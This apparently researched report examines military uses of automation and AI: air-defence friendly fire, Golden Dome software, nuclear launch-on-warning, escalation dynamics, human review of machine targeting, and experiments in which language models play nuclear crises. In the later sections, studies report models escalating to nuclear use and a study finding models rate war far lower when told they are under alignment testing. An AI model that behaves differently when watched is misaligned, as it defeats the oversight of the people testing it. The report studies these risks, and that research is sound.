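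These cases are a small part of the war's aircraft losses. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service count of 81 US aircraft destroyed or damaged by 5 October, many of them drones. Investigators could establish automation's role in the friendly-fire cases from recordings of what each screen showed, which mode each system was in and who approved the shot.

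In an earlier case, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 in December 2024 after mistaking it for a threat as it returned to its aircraft carrier. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the misidentification to the crew and does not say which mode Aegis was in.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned US missile shield that would connect sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. President Trump announced it in January 2025. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, a statement to the US Senate, the programme's director, Guetlein (2026), puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion of that by April 2026. Some outside estimates of the total cost are far higher.

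The Golden Dome missile shield depends on its command-and-control software. General Gregory Guillot, who leads US Northern Command, told Congress that the software would have to connect "probably a dozen or more" separate systems. Operators could then follow a missile on one screen from launch to interception and use any suitable sensor or weapon. A consortium of nine companies is building the software, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that they can vote to expel a member that falls behind.

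In March 2026, Guetlein described a live demonstration by the companies. He said it showed that the network was so far "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems and on course for a first operational capability by 2028. Matching the older systems this early would be useful progress, but outsiders cannot judge the comparison because he did not say how many targets the software tracked or how many errors it made.

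Two larger tests followed, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's deputy director, said they were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. Gibson promised bigger tests over the next year, but they depend on funding that Congress had not approved as of August. The programme aims to start connecting interceptors to the software by summer 2027. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reports that US forces overseas may later use the software.

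Officials have said little in public about what AI will do. At an event in April 2026, Guetlein called the shield "layered, integrated, and automated", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, included AI among the technologies it would use (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Guetlein's statement to the Senate four days later does not mention AI. By September, senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in command and control, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

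Pentagon slides from August 2025, obtained by Defense One, mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" but do not explain it. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) also reports a more specific proposal from Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who suggested moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with software recommending which interceptors to use. He said this could cut the people needed to complete an engagement from a dozen to "two men in a can". The Pentagon has not announced Wald's proposal as a plan.

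The Army has described a more cautious version. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile programmes, told Defense News in March 2025 that he wanted AI-enabled fire control to reduce the number of soldiers needed. His staff would list what each operator does, identify the data behind each decision and then write software to make the same decisions. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to return the decision to a person.

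### Arguments over automatic fire

The case for automation begins with the number of incoming missiles and the short time to respond. One person who attended the Golden Dome briefing told Defense One that the United States used to plan for about a dozen missiles from North Korea or Iran, but may now face hundreds from Russia or China. Patrick Biltgen, also of Booz Allen Hamilton, called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said "full auto mode" might be necessary in some situations (SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025)). His company sells AI to the armed forces, so it would benefit from this conclusion, but the short time available in a large missile attack supports his view. Software also does not get tired, or mistake a climb for a descent because it expects an attack.

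An unnecessary shot at a supposed warhead far above the atmosphere would mainly waste an expensive interceptor, because no airliners fly there. Near the ground, a mistaken shot could hit an airliner and kill hundreds of people. The Pentagon's slides include 11 short-range missile batteries across the United States, where controllers handle more than 40,000 flights on an ordinary day. That is about as many as the coalition flew in the whole 2003 campaign, although only some would pass within range of a battery. The greater danger to airliners near the ground is a strong reason to allow automatic fire in space earlier than near airports.

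Lozano's trigger points would help if the software could detect the cases it is likely to get wrong. In 2003 it could not, because the Tornado met every criterion for a missile. A better trigger would be a track that no second sensor has confirmed. But the operator would then receive the hardest cases with the least time left. If the software used 20 of the 30 seconds before handing over a decision, a person who had not been following the track would have 10 seconds to understand it.

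Cutting the crew from a dozen people to two could make this worse. Some of the dozen may do routine work that software can take over, but others may compare sources or question a colleague's reading. Two people would have fewer chances to notice a mistake, and automation bias might lead both to accept the software's label.

The writer Tom Nichols, quoted in Defense One, asks what Golden Dome is supposed to do and whether it has any chance of working, and warns that it could destabilise nuclear deterrence. The tests so far cannot settle whether it would work. A test at White Sands can show that a sensor passes a target to a launcher, but the range keeps civilian aircraft out during firings, so the test cannot show how often the software would mistake an airliner for a missile. To find that out, testers would have to run the software on recordings of ordinary air traffic, with faulty transponders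 and simulated attacks mixed in.

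## How automated warnings and responses could escalate a crisis

An air-defence battery that fires at the wrong aircraft may kill the people on board. A similar mistake between nuclear powers during a crisis could start a war. Automation could raise this risk by pushing leaders to act on a warning before anyone has checked it, by letting opposing systems react to each other faster than people can follow, or by making a state fear that its enemy can find and destroy its nuclear weapons. All three are more dangerous if a state plans to fire before enemy missiles land.

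### Launch on warning

A state that detects incoming nuclear missiles can launch its own on warning, wait for the first explosions to confirm the attack, or absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, and the Pentagon believes that China is developing it. Russia's nuclear policy lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory as one condition for considering nuclear use. In November 2024, Russia added a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. A large drone fleet crossing the border could therefore meet one of the policy's conditions, although the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

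A simple calculation shows when launching on warning would make sense. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the cost of losing weapons on the ground in a real attack, and W the cost of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Launching is the better choice only if:

**p × L > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + L)**

| Cost of losing the weapons, compared with starting a war by mistake | How likely the alarm must be to be real |
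|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% |
| One tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |

In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm confirmed by an independent second sensor was about 73 per cent likely to be real. That probability would justify a launch only if a state considered losing its weapons more than about a third as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. These numbers are illustrative, and a leader would also have to weigh the deaths the launch would cause. But the example shows that submarines that can survive an attack make false alarms less dangerous, because a state that has them loses less by waiting.

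### Faster warnings and the time to check them

Faster warning should give leaders more time to decide, because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. In Bruce Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, the president's briefing starts at about minute 9 and the decision is due by about minute 17. If better software brought the briefing forward by two minutes, the president would have about ten minutes instead of eight.

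The extra minutes would not by themselves provide more evidence, because ground radars cannot detect the missiles before about minute 10, however fast the software is. A briefing at minute 7 would leave the president with only satellite data for at least three minutes, instead of one. The earlier start would help if the president used the time to question the warning and wait for the radars, but not if the president simply decided two minutes sooner.

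Commanders may also take precautions as soon as a warning arrives. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary published by RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, Dennis Phua argues that software can speed up detection much more than it can speed up judgments about an enemy's intentions. He gives the example of China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. Software could count the ships in seconds without showing which of these explanations was right.

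A government that is unsure whether a warning is real may move forces or raise its readiness as a precaution. The other side may interpret those steps as preparation for an attack and take precautions of its own, which seem to confirm the original warning. Phua suggests that before acting on an AI-enabled warning, leaders ask whether the response is visible and reversible, and whether it creates commitments or narrows their later options. By this test, checking a second sensor is safer than sending up aircraft, which US forces did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

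Phua accepts that early warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes dangerous. His argument is plausible, but he gives no example of AI causing this kind of escalation. The effect of faster warning will depend on whether governments use the extra time to check the alarm or simply act sooner.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Suppose two states each have software that raises the alert level of their own forces when the other side's rises. State A's software responds to each increase with one 0.9 times as large, and state B's responds with one 1.3 times as large. Each round, in which both states respond once, multiplies the increase by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after 20 rounds it is about 23 times its original size. This happens even though A's rule is restrained enough that the increases would die out if both states used it.

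Those 20 rounds last 20 hours if people take half an hour over each response, but less than seven minutes if software takes 10 seconds. Speed determines whether anyone has time to stop the exchange, though not whether it grows. Neither state could calculate the danger in advance, because each keeps its rules secret from the other.

Financial markets have already had a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how automated trading made the fall worse. One firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading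 programs bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

The Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, during the day. In the futures market, an automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

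Some of this applies to military systems. The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when it was partly a symptom of the crash. Military software could likewise treat an enemy's automatic response as a sign of hostile intent. Automatic systems can also be deceived. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders, although experts dispute how much he contributed to the crash. An enemy could similarly use decoys to provoke a reaction.

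The market remedies depend on an exchange that can see every order, apply one set of rules to all traders and halt them all at once. No authority has that power over two opposing armed forces. A crisis hotline is the closest equivalent to a trading halt, but it works only if both governments use it in time. A missile strike, unlike a trade, cannot be cancelled afterwards. However, ships and aircraft move far more slowly than trades, and a nuclear launch still needs human authorisation, so there would usually be more chances to intervene in a military confrontation.

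### RAND's wargame and the loss of drones

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the US think tank RAND Corporation, describes a wargame set in a future conflict in which AI and autonomous systems were widespread. Players represented the governments of the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. They could set how much their forces did without human approval, and some used those settings to signal resolve. Systems set to act autonomously then used force in situations that the players had not foreseen and in which they did not want to fight.

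RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation in a wargame it ran. It also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The study was exploratory and used only one wargame, so it shows how such escalation might happen but not how often. The result also depended on the designers' assumptions about how autonomous forces would behave.

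Drones can also make a crisis easier to contain, because shooting one down kills no crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national-security professionals play through similar incidents. They retaliated less strongly for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

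His participants were also more willing to send drones on risky missions, which could lead to more incidents. If drones made incidents three times as common but each was half as likely to escalate, the overall risk would rise by half. Another concern, from RAND's game, is that crewed forces may deter an enemy better because their crews' lives are at stake. So although drones reduce the pressure to retaliate for a single loss, they will not necessarily make war less likely.

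### Surveillance and the fear of a first strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of the other's weapons would survive an attack to allow retaliation. States protect their weapons by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers by road. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses concerns that advanced AI could locate both, or make missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

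More frequent surveillance would make mobile launchers much easier for an attacker to find. If a launcher moves at up to 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite last saw it an hour ago, it could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the satellite saw it ten minutes ago, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. Software that recognises launchers could then search that area before the launcher moves much further.

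A successful first strike would still be extremely difficult. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37 per cent. The outcomes might not be independent, because one weakness in the launchers' camouflage could expose them all, but one good decoy design might also fool the attacker's software everywhere. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the attacker had AI far more intelligent than people.

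However, Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. In the calculation above, that fear raises L, so a less certain alarm is enough to justify a launch. A fearful state could also build more weapons or give local commanders permission to fire them. Its rival cannot easily reassure it, because the rival would have to reveal how its surveillance works to prove that it is ineffective.

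Ukrainian drones damaged one of Russia's early-warning radars in 2024 and attacked bomber bases in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These attacks are a limited test of the risk of escalation, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so Russia had no reason to think that the attacks were the start of a nuclear first strike.

### Perimeter

In the last years of the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared a strike that would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". Blair described the system publicly in 1993. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Nicholas Thompson's Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) add detail from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, especially Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter.

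These accounts agree on the main points. Perimeter included command missiles that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union tested this in November 1984 and put the system into service the next year. In Thompson's account, the system was normally dormant, and a senior official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them and had also lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.

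The rumour is that Perimeter could retaliate without human involvement. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The evidence for the officers' role is mostly testimony, and no published technical document shows exactly what the equipment could do without them. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service. No reliable public evidence shows how it works today or whether it uses AI.

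Rendall and colleagues call the "Dead Hand", or Perimeter, a precedent for automating launch decisions. If the former officers' accounts are accurate, that is only partly right, because Perimeter automated the checks and the transfer of authority but left the launch to people. Yarynich also argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching at once. This is a good argument for a system that waits for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than missile launches. But few people would be left to correct an error, and the officers would decide with almost no information from outside.

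Governments have strong reasons not to automate nuclear launch. A leader who did so would give up control over the most important decision in a war and could lose the country because of a software fault. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear use. A weak state that fears losing its leaders or its weapons in a first strike will probably be the most tempted to automate. An experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggests that an automated threat may also be more credible because nobody can back down from it.

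### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Even if people make every launch decision, AI could influence the reports and options they see. A chatbot's error has already brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the US plan to connect its armed forces' sensors and commanders also covers nuclear command, control and communications. This makes language models' behaviour in a crisis worth studying, though it does not mean that one will advise on nuclear use.

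*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which eight fictional nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten simulations of each combination. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

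All five models escalated at first, and in some simulations the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. In simulations with a neutral start, 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. These models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

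Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated the neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.4 to 3.3. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

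Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that the escalation in such games is not fixed, but they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, so a lower escalation score might reflect passive advice rather than good advice. If a short instruction can make a model more cautious, a different one could make it more aggressive.

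### The King's College London preprint

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a preprint from King's College London, Payne (2026) had newer models play against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their choices did not have to match their announcements.

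In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or moved its nuclear forces as a signal. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is meant for the battlefield. For each model, the table gives the share of its games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
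|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars started this way, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

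Threats usually failed, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the scenarios.

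The game also encouraged aggression. Every match produced a winner, one of the fictional leaders had a reputation for taking risks, and some scenarios described an opportunity that might not come again. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been trying to win a game, so its choice is weak evidence of the advice it would give a real government.

A later experiment without an opponent or a prize found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

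Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from how the researchers counted nuclear use, because Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average and a single nuclear strike was enough to count the whole game. The rest is probably because models answered a single question in the other experiment, while in Payne's games each side responded to the other's last move.

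### What simulated play can show about real systems

The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect bias or real differences in the countries' nuclear policies.

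The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to win a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five launched in nearly every condition. In a scenario it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, although the scenario was in English both times. The high launch rates partly measure how well the models followed the game's logic, because the rules made a launch the best move and did not mention civilians.

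Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Telling them in one added sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. A model that is told the purpose of a safety test could therefore look more cautious than it would be in use.

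These experiments can reveal weaknesses that developers should look for, such as sudden escalation, sensitivity to deadlines and inconsistent advice, but they cannot give the probability that a real command system would escalate. An armed force would add its own instructions, documents and software to a model, and Jensen and colleagues note that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues provides some evidence of how models compare with people. Models playing a US–China wargame in that study could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

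In the language-model simulations described here, no person could question or reject the model's advice. A more informative experiment would put military staffs through the same crisis exercise, give a randomly chosen half of them a model's advice, and compare the two groups' decisions.

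## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

Armed forces that use AI to recommend targets or direct weapons usually have a person who can reject its proposals. The safety this adds depends on how many of the AI's errors that person catches.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. A system with a human in the loop would let 15 of those errors through if the reviewer caught 70 per cent of them, and 40 if the reviewer caught 20 per cent.

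Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If the first reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones, the force loses about 48 good recommendations to stop 35 bad ones. This may be a good exchange for air strikes, because a wrong approval can kill civilians while a wrong rejection often only delays a strike, but it could be a bad one for a battery under missile attack.

### What a check requires

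Supervisors need time to catch machine errors, and Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish two reasons why they may have too little. In nuclear warning, the missiles' flight time sets the limit. In other operations, commanders create the shortage by expecting people to keep up with the software. Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that faster warning software would give leaders more time, because staff would have to verify its output. Staff check conventional warnings too, so only the extra verification time would offset the gain in speed. If a warning came two minutes earlier but took three minutes longer to verify, leaders would lose a minute.

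The supervisor also needs information from outside the software. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 did not have it. Annett and Giordano argue in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that software can narrow a person's judgment before the review begins, because it ranks and frames the options. A reviewer who sees a list of ten targets can reject one of them but has little chance of noticing an eleventh that the software missed.

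Supervisors who know where the software tends to fail can check those cases most closely, such as snowy scenes for a model trained only on summer images.

Supervisors need the authority to refuse a machine's recommendation, and they must be able to use it without harming their careers. Amoroso and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, who observed that an official "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong" but can blame the AI after accepting bad advice. An operator may therefore approve a recommendation they think is probably wrong.

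### The nine-country experiment

People can trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias. They can also trust it too little, rejecting its advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the features clearly.

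In most rounds, respondents then received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge corrects this. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

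Respondents were sometimes right to change their answers, because the advice was often correct. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than guessing would produce, so many had good reason to take advice. The results are therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

### The West Point study

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using the easier rounds, in which respondents could work out the right answer from a guide.

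| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row are higher than the shares in the second mainly because they leave out the rounds with correct advice. They also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) and the public (15.0 to 21.3 per cent) do not overlap, so the cadets were less prone to automation bias on this task.

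The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about four in nine of these, or 524, came with AI advice. The results cover 516 rounds, close to that total, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to switch. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

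The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was, as good supervisors should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results but say they cannot prove it. Only 45 per cent of the cadets they invited completed the survey. The public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are not yet officers, and sergeants or older commanders might respond differently.

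### When people cannot check the evidence

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance on AI in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

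The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, conducted online, 423 participants reversed 67 per cent of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A machine's assessment shown only as text was almost as persuasive as one from a robot with a human face and voice.

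These rates are not directly comparable with those from West Point, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The cadets could also compare an aircraft's features with a guide, while the drone participants had only a brief memory to check the robot's answer against. People who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to defer to the robot. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and their participants were not military staff.

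People seem warier when the advice is about ethics. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none wrote about following the robot blindly. Their responses are weak evidence of how they would act under pressure, because people may not notice, or admit, that they are deferring to a machine.

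Neither the nine-country survey nor the West Point study tests people under combat stress or on a long watch. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and the advice they received was wrong about half the time. A real operator may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. The surveys also leave out errors of omission, in which a person misses a threat because the software raised no alarm.

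### More targets than people can review

Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify 12,000 enemy assets in a week. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 200 hours, or five people working 40-hour weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people, and more during a large attack, because the detections would not arrive evenly.

Ukraine is short of people to check machine recommendations. The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. It warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly re-examine. That is a reasonable inference from the volume of targets and the shortage of staff, but the article gives no review times or error rates to show how often it happens.

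Amoroso and colleagues cite more detailed claims about rushed reviews of targets in Gaza, drawn from investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Anonymous Israeli military sources told the two outlets that software had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The same reporting put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. If that account is right, the check could not have caught a man wrongly marked as a militant.

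Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a more careful reviewer would have made little difference, because the commanders had already decided to tolerate a certain number of errors.

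In US Air Force experiments, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-management problems in an hour, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person would need 50 hours to check 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each. A commander needs only one good plan for each problem, so software could narrow the roughly 300 options per problem to three, but the commander would then depend on the software's ranking as well as its plans.

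### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control requires that a person be able to influence a decision to use force, not merely approve it. The campaign group Article 36 used the idea in 2013 debates about autonomous weapons to distinguish real control from a formality. Amoroso and colleagues say the person should catch the machine's failures, take responsibility for the result, and make the moral judgment.

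They argue that the same standard should apply to decision-support systems, even though a person always makes the final decision. A person without the time or means to verify a recommendation cannot catch a failure, and so cannot fill the first role.

Amoroso and colleagues adapt criteria that the International Committee of the Red Cross published for autonomous weapons in 2021. Under their version, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's perceptions are true, carefully judge its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. To achieve this, they recommend interfaces that slow important decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that encourages scepticism. They want governments to write these measures into a treaty or, failing that, into military manuals.

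Their argument is strongest where commanders choose the pace. If an army can wait an hour before striking a building, it has little excuse for giving the reviewer 20 seconds. The argument is harder to apply when the enemy sets the pace, as in a mass drone attack. The Cipher Brief recommends reserving human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and using supervised automation for urgent defence.

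The proposed standard also lacks a threshold, so a government could claim to meet it with a very weak check. The standard could, for example, require reviewers to catch a set share of errors in realistic tests, within the time they would have in an operation.

### False security or a better team

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop creates a "false sense of security". Commanders may trust a weak system more because someone reviews its output, and the reviewer may assume that engineers would not have fielded software that was often wrong. Kahn also points out that human control can make a system worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably.

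A catapult launch is well suited to automation because engineers can measure the forces involved and test the software on the same manoeuvre many times. Software that identifies targets has to deal with unfamiliar settings and enemies who try to deceive it, so good test results are less reassuring.

The opposing view is that trained operators with good tools do better than either people or software alone. Kahn partly agrees, arguing that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage automation bias because they can control how they train users and test systems. The West Point results support her, though they do not show that cadets with AI did better than cadets without it.

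An experiment with 131 Australian students allows a rough comparison. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), the students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, it also showed how it had scored each vehicle. The last two rows of the table combine the students' results for right and wrong advice.

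| Who chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 75% |
| Students alone, in practice missions | 83% |
| Students with the software's recommendation | About 83% |
| Students with the recommendation and its reasoning | About 87% |

When the students were given only the software's recommendation, they were faster than in practice but no more accurate. When they were also given its reasoning, they did better than they or the software had done alone. This gain is uncertain, because the students had already completed the 20 practice missions and may have improved with experience.

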